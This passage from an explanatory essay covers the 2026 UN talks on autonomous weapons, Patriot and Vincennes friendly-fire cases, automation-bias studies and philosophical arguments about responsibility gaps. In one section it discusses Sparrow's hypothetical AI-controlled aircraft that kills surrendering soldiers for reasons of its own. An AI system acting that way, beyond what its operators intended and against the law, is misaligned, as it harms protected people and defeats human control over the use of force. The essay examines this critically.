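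These cuts leave manufacturers largely out of the text. In *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (2026), written for the Dutch think tank HCSS, Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg found that the report places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous capabilities. If Veldmark had designed a misleading display for the coastal battery, Torrin would have to look elsewhere for a rule that the company had broken.

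### The last day of the talks

The delegates had not finished by late afternoon on 4 September, when their mandate was about to expire. In den Bosch suspended the formal meeting, proposed to "stop the clock" and called everyone back for half past seven. They adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, although it is officially dated 4 September.

The *Washington Post* reconstructed that day in an article on 26 September, which the Indian news agency IANS summarised in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors, after the UN had switched off its cameras and observers had left. According to the newspaper, the two delegations removed:

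- the requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner;
- the requirement to take ethical considerations into account;
- a provision for people to review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

The US and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. The changes came so quickly that smaller delegations struggled to keep up, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that also drew on the *Post*.

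The newspaper relied on three unnamed people and on documents it had seen, and neither government responded to its questions. Other evidence supports the story. Human Rights Watch separately named the same two states, and Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

The words "predictable" and "reliable" were not in the December draft. Delegates added them in 2026 and later removed them, so comparing that draft with the final report would not reveal the deletion. In a working paper for the August session, the ICRC (2026) welcomed a paragraph that required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It linked the paragraph to the ban on indiscriminate attacks, because users cannot limit the effects of a weapon whose behaviour they cannot anticipate. Mexico told the group that such requirements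 provided a foundation for meaningful human control and accountability, according to another United Nations transcript. Traceability is particularly relevant to a mistaken engagement because investigators need a way to find out why the software classed an object as a target.

In den Bosch acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not regard terms such as "reliable" as agreed terms in IHL and saw no shared interpretation of them. He tried to keep the paragraph by explaining what each term required in this context. The objection has some force, because a government could reasonably ask how reliable a weapon must be to count as "reliable". But the same governments accepted "control" and "human judgment", even though they disagree about what those mean too.

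The reported deletion of human review is harder to judge. The closest clause in the December draft provided for a human to assess legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Someone could make that assessment when activating the weapon, without seeing any particular target. A rule that a person must review each target before an attack would have been much stricter, and hardly any weapon fitting the description in paragraph 25 could have met it.

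### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the Review Conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. When the conference met in Geneva in November, more states supported a treaty than ever before. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' count of states supporting a legally binding instrument had risen to 98, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

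A majority supported a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons, but Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the failure to American and Russian opposition.

On 20 November the conference reached a compromise. The GGE will continue drafting a set of rules until 2028, but the parties did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding and asked the group for a recommendation, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). If the group continues to work by consensus, the governments that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 will also be able to block a recommendation for binding rules.

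### Whether existing law is enough

Everyone in the talks accepts that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether its general rules are enough or states also need specific ones.

Austria argued at the preparatory meeting that without common rules there would be a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which could undermine existing law. It wanted a protocol separating acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones, and it saw no use in another round of discussion. South Africa also asked for a negotiating mandate after more than a decade of deliberation. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but would accept a combination of binding rules and political commitments. Panama doubted that further talks without such a mandate were worth the cost, and proposed limiting them to five days. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the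 ICRC had jointly renewed their appeal for a treaty.

Russia replied that international humanitarian law fully applies to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing arguments for preventive restrictions or prohibitions. It added that these weapons have large advantages and can reduce harm in war. Russia considers human control important for complying with the law, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of control.

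Turkey agreed to the September report only on the understanding that it created no new obligations. It stated that "control" and "human judgment" set no legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law and do not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a treaty. India, which was less categorical, opposed stigmatising new technologies or impeding legitimate research, pointed out that states face different security situations, and asked for more time to deliberate.

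At the same meeting, the United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement. It wanted a mandate of several years to work out how existing IHL applies, with specialised subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Two diplomats told the Reuters reporter Le Poidevin that, before the report was adopted, the United States had formally approached at least six countries to seek support for its position on the draft. One of the diplomats took this as a sign that it was trying to reach consensus.

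China said less than the others. It supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not say whether the rules should be binding.

The case for relying on existing law is partly right. Attacking civilians is already unlawful with any weapon, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not change that. Russia may also be right that some autonomous weapons will spare civilians, but that does not justify leaving less accurate ones without specific limits.

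But existing law differs from state to state. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains detailed rules on precautions and on reviewing new weapons. It therefore insisted that even the clauses containing "must" apply to each state only to the extent of its own obligations, and declined to acknowledge that they reflect settled customary law. If Halvia had signed the protocol and Torrin had not, the two governments could endorse the whole September report and still disagree about what Renn had to do before activating the battery. A treaty could give them a common rule if both joined it.

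Supporters of a treaty could try to negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did with the ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a decision. Russia, South Africa and South Korea warned against moving the talks, and the United States has opposed even preliminary work on military AI in the General Assembly. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes a vote on holding a three-day exchange of views in 2026. The United States voted against the exchange, fearing a first step towards global governance, and Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it. A treaty made this way could influence states that did not join, but it would not bind them.

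### The American directive

The United States has had national rules on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version of Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", because American officials think the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. The standard applies to the decision to use force, so a commander can meet it by activating a suitable weapon in suitable circumstances, without anyone having to control each attack.

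The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Its main safeguard is that senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. Among other things, they must establish that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

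Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed base or ship against attacks that come very fast or in great numbers. If Halvia had copied the American rules, its coastal battery would probably have qualified for the exemption. The designers would still have had to test the battery in realistic conditions and give Aro a display that a trained operator could readily understand.

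The directive is stricter in some respects than the text that American diplomats accepted in Geneva. 凤凰网 pointed out that several of its provisions resemble those that the United States had removed there. The reason may be that a government can rewrite its own directive whenever it likes, whereas wording in the UN report could end up in a treaty.

The Pentagon may be about to relax its own standard as well. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) warned that a January Pentagon memo on AI had apparently removed the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of judgement. The memo's effect is uncertain, because the directive still contained the requirement in September, according to IANS. In June, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. By late September, around the end of that period, the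 government had not released a new version.

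## Why a human supervisor may fail to stop a mistaken attack

To stop a mistaken attack, the operator supervising a weapon has to notice it, find out that the target is the wrong one, and intervene before the weapon fires. Supervision can fail in several ways:

- Too little time: the weapon fires before the operator can find out what the target is.
- Too many alerts: the operator could check any one of them, but not all of them.
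- A misleading display: the screen leaves out the fact that would reveal the mistake, or makes it easy to misread.
- Misplaced trust: the operator could find the mistake but accepts the machine's classification without checking it enough, which is automation bias.
- Lost communications: somebody elsewhere knows what the target is but cannot tell the operator.

### False alarms and workload

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the objects that a radar tracks is hostile. The software catches 99 per cent of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, and the software flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

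99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent. An operator who knows only that the software is "99 per cent accurate" will trust each alarm far too much. The result depends heavily on how common threats are. If 1 in 10 tracks were hostile, as might happen during a mass missile attack, about 92 per cent of the same software's alarms would be real.

Suppose an alert arrives every 5 seconds and takes 20 seconds to check. One operator can check three of the twelve alerts that arrive each minute, so after ten minutes 90 have gone unchecked. If 9 per cent of alerts are real, about 82 of those 90 are false and 8 are real. A weapon that fires unless someone stops it would attack all 90, while one that waits for approval would attack none and let the 8 real threats through. Halvia could assign four operators, but they would have to work without a pause. It could also have one operator spend 5 seconds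 on each alert, but that is too short to check any of them.

Threats were even rarer during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *Patriot System Performance* (2005), a review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. With about 60 batteries in the field, Patriots may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. They fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, a far lower error rate than the imaginary classifier's. But there were so few missiles to shoot at that those incidents made up 2 of the 11 engagements.

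### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

A Patriot battery's operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode but only on the loop in automatic mode, which means the battery fires unless someone stops it. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist, recalls in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else to hit. Patriots operate at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, in which ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement.

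On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery's crew. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF inquiry.

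Two of the causes were technical. The software defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly, covering models from all over the world and not just those that Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge with a "friend" signal, had a fault. This was most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

Gaps in the armed forces' preparation also contributed to the mistake. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. The inquiry thought better information would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

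The crew followed their rules of engagement. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and the training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. Their trust was misplaced in this case, and if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to "ready". Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley, the officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare for an engagement. The first available launcher fired automatically and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The officer either did not know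 that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. This was an accidental launch as well as a mistaken engagement, because the officer had not decided to fire.

An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) attributes the Patriot's computer malfunction to an earlier problem, a disconnect between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its software. That explanation fits the standby arrangement well, because a designer who had watched crews at work might have foreseen that an order to get ready would in effect be an order to fire.

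### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, then a new combat system that combines radar tracks with other data. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the event from the ship's data tapes and found that Aegis had tracked the airliner accurately but the crew had misread or misreported the system's data.

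The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The airliner transmitted only a civilian code, but a sailor responsible for identification saw a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The sailor had selected the airliner on the screen, but the device that read the codes stayed set to the original distance instead of following the plane. For almost 90 seconds it remained pointed at the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground probably sent the code the sailor saw.

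People in the control room then reported that the supposed fighter was descending towards the ship. The tapes show that it was climbing the whole time. When the ship launched its missiles, the aircraft was at about 12,950 feet and 385 knots, but the ship later reported it at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. The investigators could not fully explain the discrepancy. An officer may have read out the distance, which was falling, and others may have mistaken it for the altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who already expects an attack unconsciously distorts new information to fit.

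The captain had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and most of his attention was on the gunboats. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the identification did not change. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, judged the aircraft no threat, and two of the frigate's crew recalled identifying it as an airliner.

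A senior commander approved the engagement from elsewhere, but he had no usable live data link and could not check the reports from the *Vincennes*. The crew also radioed repeated warnings to the airliner, but its pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency, and the warnings did not clearly identify which aircraft they were for.

The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, but the design made it easier for the crew to make errors. The captain's large screen did not display altitude directly, so he relied on operators to read it from small consoles and call it out. The report recommended adding altitude to the large screen and making the code reader follow a selected aircraft.

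The US military was investigating itself, so its conclusion that nobody was culpable deserves some scepticism. It also had a reason to clear an expensive new system. Still, the altitude finding is hard to dismiss because it comes from recorded data and contradicts the crew's account. It is less certain that the error was decisive in the captain's decision to fire. The investigating officer wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the altitude reports were unlikely to have been decisive.

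| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Iran Air 655, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Software's description of a missile was too broad; the aircraft's identification system failed | Radar interference produced a false missile track | Sensor data were accurate; large screen lacked altitude; code reader did not follow the aircraft |
| People at the time | Crew followed their rules and training and did not wait | Officer ordered launchers to ready without realising they would fire | Operators linked a military code to the airliner and reported a climbing aircraft as descending |
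| Earlier decisions | Army taught crews to trust the system and deployed the battery before its communications equipment arrived | Commanders relied on standby while leaving batteries in automatic mode | Navy ships had too little current information about airline traffic |

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. People follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission), or they fail to act because it gave no alert (an error of omission). The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

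Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested reliance on AI with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The suggestion was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

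Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received a suggestion. When the suggestion came from an AI, the estimated probability of changing was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

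But some of the suggestions were right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to listen to someone else.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a newer experiment that separated good advice from bad. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. The study compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey, from 2022, who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer from the picture, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of all trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2 per cent for the civilians and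 8.3 per cent for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which the paper counts as algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high. According to the paper, the analysis covered only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials is about what one would expect from all the easier rounds with AI advice. The "rejections" may therefore include people who were already right and had no reason to change. The figures for following wrong advice do not have this problem, because they count only people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

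The cadets' result is encouraging, but it does not show that a Patriot crew would follow a wrong classification only 8 per cent of the time. The cadets were not under fire, and about half the advice they got was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, and a real crew may have seen a system work correctly for months. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, which matter a great deal for a supervisor who is supposed to interrupt an automatic weapon.

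The same paper describes the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion in which the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of a civilian airliner. The official report does not support this. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgement. Aegis supplied the altitude, speed and civilian code from which people could have inferred that the aircraft was an airliner. The crew's error was more that they misread this data and trusted one another's reports than that they overruled a conclusion from Aegis.

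### Machine-proposed targets in Gaza and Iran

Decision-support systems raise a different version of the problem, because no attack happens until a person approves it. Israel used two such systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza. Accounts differ on how carefully people reviewed the recommendations. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to decide on a target Lavender proposed. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, citing a *Washington Post* article from December 2024. They believe the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

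That view also rests on press reporting, so how long reviewers took remains uncertain. If it is right, automation bias would not be the main explanation for mistaken attacks. A commander who accepts a lower level of confidence will get more proposals, and more of them will be wrong. A reviewer could apply that standard conscientiously and still approve an attack on a civilian.

Even less is publicly known about the war with Iran in 2026. Citing a Bloomberg report from March, Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively and that information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They call such software a key part of how the United States could attack thousands of targets in a short time. They give no figures for how long people spent on each target, how many proposals they rejected, or how many mistaken attacks began with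 a recommendation from Maven. Without these figures, nobody can tell how thoroughly people reviewed the targets.

Before the war, an American corps using Maven needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had required more than two thousand in Iraq in 2003. Much of the saving presumably came from using software to collect and sort information, which it does well. But if proposals arrive faster and fewer people examine them, each person has less time per proposal, unless checking has also become quicker.

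### Mistakes without automation

Unaided people also attack the wrong targets. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

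Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close combat, where it would have to judge whether a child by the roadside is playing or planting a bomb. His example only partly supports both claims. A system with independent sensors could have caught the error, but one that relied on the same intercepts and reports might have given him another reason to fire.

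The evidence that automation can reduce harm is firmer. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and one as a probable success, and the missiles caused no damage or loss of life among coalition forces. Aegis measured the airliner's altitude correctly when several experienced sailors had it wrong. The board also recorded a third friendly-fire incident in 2003, in which the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. A fair comparison would therefore count the mistakes that people make without the machine as well as those they fail to catch when supervising it.

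### Training, displays and slower modes

Training helps only if it teaches the right habit. The Tornado inquiry described the Patriot crew as fully trained, and their training made them quicker to fire. The *Vincennes* investigators proposed more useful training, in which some target drones in missile exercises would behave like airliners. The West Point experiment is consistent with training working, but the researchers did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, so they could not show that training caused the result.

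Staying alert is a harder problem. After the 2003 incidents, an American general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens, and the more reliable the weapon is, the less practice they get at catching its errors.

Better displays address errors that training may not. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that experience with pilots shows interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users. It recommends consistent design, particularly for systems that will later be upgraded. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. This goes a little too far, since the investigators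 of both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot proposed changes to systems already in use, but it is true for the operator on duty. If Sergeant Aro's console shows only a symbol and the word "hostile", the sergeant cannot tell from it that the target is a patrol aircraft, however well trained.

Testing before deployment is the best chance to find such faults, so the rushed revision of the Pentagon's directive matters. In a letter released in June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons or from strikes on targets recommended by AI (Senator Gallego's office, 2026).

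A slower mode gives people time to use what the display shows them, but it works only if the operator knows exactly what will end the pause. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over the Patriot, and a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. The standby arrangement that came next was also meant to slow things down, but it failed because one order both readied the launchers and released a missile.

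Slowing down is also risky when the threat is real. In semi-automatic mode, the Halvian battery would not have fired on the Torrin patrol aircraft, because the launch would have needed a command and Aro did nothing. But if the aircraft had been a missile and Aro had hesitated in the same way, the missile would have hit the battery or whatever the battery was protecting.

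## Whether anyone is morally responsible for a machine's mistake

Sergeant Aro could not have found out from the console what the aircraft was, so blaming Aro for the launch seems unfair. Colonel Renn never chose the aircraft as a target, and Veldmark's engineers may have done everything Halvia asked of them. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when someone ought to answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. They disagree about whether autonomous weapons create such gaps, and some think it is wrong to use a weapon that does.

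### Blame, explanation and compensation

Accounts of blame usually set three conditions. The person must have had some control over what happened, must have known the relevant facts or should have known them, and must have been at fault, by intending the harm, taking an unreasonable risk of it or being careless. Deserving punishment may require more. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, not just ordinary negligence.

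People who deserve no blame may still owe an explanation or compensation. Suppose a hospital director approves a risky operation for good reasons and the patient dies. The director did nothing wrong but should still explain to the family why the hospital took the risk. Philosophers call this duty answerability. Or suppose a tree that looked healthy falls from someone's garden onto a neighbour's car. The owner has no decision to defend, yet it may be fair for the owner or an insurer to pay for the damage.

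The person who has to explain a harm is often also the one who deserves the blame and has to pay. In Danaher's example, a drunk driver who injures a pedestrian caused the harm, is to blame for it and has to pay. When a machine causes the harm, these duties may fall on different people, so even if nobody is to blame, someone may still have to explain what happened or pay for it.

### Matthias on machines that learn

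Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, began with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines and other products. If a candle burns down a house while its owner is using it properly, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. Users learn from instructions, even unwritten ones, how a product will behave, which gives them control over it. In some accidents, nobody is responsible. If a vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm while a technician is steering it by radio with a 20-minute delay, society treats the loss as bad luck and shares the cost.

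Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and remembers which kinds of ground were easy to cross. It falls into a hole because of something it learned on Mars. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle collected the data after it landed. Matthias made the same point about a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. His argument runs roughly as follows:

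1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Some machines keep learning while in use, so their behaviour depends on experience that neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict or check.
3. Nobody, therefore, has enough control over some of the things these machines do.
4. It is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible for those things.
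5. Society will not give up such machines, so it has to deal with the gap.

The second premise rests on how the software works. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers. Engineers can test the network, but they cannot read the numbers like a list of rules. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable if it learns while in service.

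This applies to fewer weapons than it may seem to. Engineers can stop software from learning once it is in service and test the version that soldiers will use. Miller (2025) points out in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* that a weapon may be fairly predictable if it cannot learn during a mission. A network that has stopped learning can still surprise its makers, but they can estimate how often it goes wrong.

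Matthias dismissed statistics of this kind. Even if 97 per cent of lifts operate within 1 per cent of their optimal performance, he wrote, that does not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. This is true, but people are often responsible for risks without knowing exactly what will go wrong. Someone who drives too fast past a school does not know which child they might hit. Matthias himself allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly warning buyers of the dangers. His first premise is too strict if it requires people to predict each particular failure. If it only requires them to predict which kinds of failure are likely and how common they will be, the makers and users of a well-tested weapon can often meet it.

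### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an aircraft controlled by sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or misidentified them. It has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would be guilty of a war crime, and Sparrow asked whom a court should try instead. His argument has six steps:

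1. A just war requires that it be possible to hold someone fairly responsible for the deaths in it, especially the deaths of civilians.
2. It is therefore wrong to use any kind of weapon that typically makes this impossible.
3. The candidates are the programmer, the commander and the machine.
4. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less fair it is to hold the programmer or the commander responsible for what it does.
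5. Nobody can hold the machine responsible.
6. It is therefore wrong to use a sufficiently autonomous weapon.

Sparrow gave two kinds of reason for the first premise. The first is that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why they died. The second is that if nobody could identify the people responsible for war crimes, nobody could prosecute them, and armies would fight very differently. He accepted that there may be nobody to hold responsible in some individual cases, including accidents, but he objected to weapons that make this normal.

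If the programmer warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, those who use it anyway take on the responsibility. More fundamentally, a machine that learns from experience may make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander is a more plausible candidate for responsibility. If a weapon were merely inaccurate, Sparrow would hold the commander responsible, just as an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. But he thought a truly autonomous weapon would choose its own targets, and the commander's orders would influence that choice without determining it.

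We could hold the machine responsible only if we could punish it, and punishment only makes sense if the machine can suffer in a way that matters to us. If we punished it and later found it innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. A machine like that would be a person, so sending it to war in place of human soldiers would defeat the purpose of keeping people out of combat.

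Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to be responsible for what they do. An army could declare the commander responsible for an autonomous weapon, but it would then sometimes punish officers for decisions they had not made. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who has to answer for them.

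His example is very different from the Halvian battery, which compares radar data with a description and has no purposes of its own. Its error resembles a shell landing off target more than a decision to murder prisoners. Sparrow himself thought that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. His argument is therefore weakest for the kinds of weapon that armies have. But he also described a problem that exists today. A pilot may have to attack within seconds because software has labelled an icon as hostile. The pilot still makes the decision, but whether it is right depends on whether the label is correct.

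By 2016 Sparrow was looking for a different basis for his objection to autonomous weapons. In *Robots and Respect*, he reviewed the existing criticisms and provisionally concluded that none of them ruled out using such weapons ethically in limited roles against particular kinds of target. Robillard went further in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), rejecting the responsibility gap argument and denying that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

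### Negligence and tolerable failure

*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) uses the comparison with child soldiers to argue against Sparrow. It accepts that responsibility gaps exist. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen this, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But child soldiers do not kill by themselves. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, is responsible for killings by the children he abducted and armed. Even for a legitimate task, it is negligent to give dangerous equipment to someone who cannot use it competently, such as a car to a learner driver without an instructor. Simpson and Müller conclude that people who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon are responsible for its unjust killings in the same way.

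This undermines Sparrow's fourth premise, because a weapon's independence does not excuse the people who send it into battle. They are not necessarily negligent, though, since a commander might have good evidence that a weapon kills fewer civilians than human soldiers would.

For such cases, Simpson and Müller compare weapons to bridges. Suppose a bridge is meant to carry vehicles of up to 5 tons. If it collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and the inspector who approved it probably is too. But if the bridge collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because making every bridge strong enough for such a flood would take money that could do more good elsewhere. Every engineered system has a required level of reliability, and nobody is to blame for failing to exceed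 it.

A weapon could have such a level too. The authorities would set it, engineers would build to it and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions it was designed for. Anyone who failed in their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Some deaths would remain for which nobody was to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this gap and deny that it makes the weapon wrong to use, which means rejecting Sparrow's first two premises as far as blame is concerned. They impose two conditions:

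- The risk to non-combatants must be lower than it would be if only human soldiers were fighting.
- The risk must also be as low as is technically feasible.

The obvious objection is that one country's soldiers become safer while the other country's civilians bear the risk of malfunctions. Simpson and Müller answer it with arithmetic, building on an example from the philosopher James Lenman. They suppose that 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and that there are four possible ways to reduce the number of deaths.

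| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Protect most people at the expense of some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Reduce everyone's risk unequally | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |
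| Quarter everyone's risk | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Protecting most people at the expense of some saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it exposes a million people to five times their original risk for the benefit of the others. Lowering everyone's risk by unequal amounts makes nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could reduce risk in this second way, with soldiers at no risk and enemy civilians at less risk than before. Quartering everyone's risk would be fairer, but they say the technology offers no equivalent.

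This is a good answer if every group of civilians is safer, but the average risk can fall while the risk to some groups rises. A weapon might kill fewer civilians overall while regularly mistaking farm machinery for armoured vehicles. Farmers would then be like the million people whose risk went up. They would have a legitimate complaint by Simpson and Müller's own standard, which requires precautions for the sake of each person affected. An army would need to know what kinds of mistake a weapon makes as well as how many.

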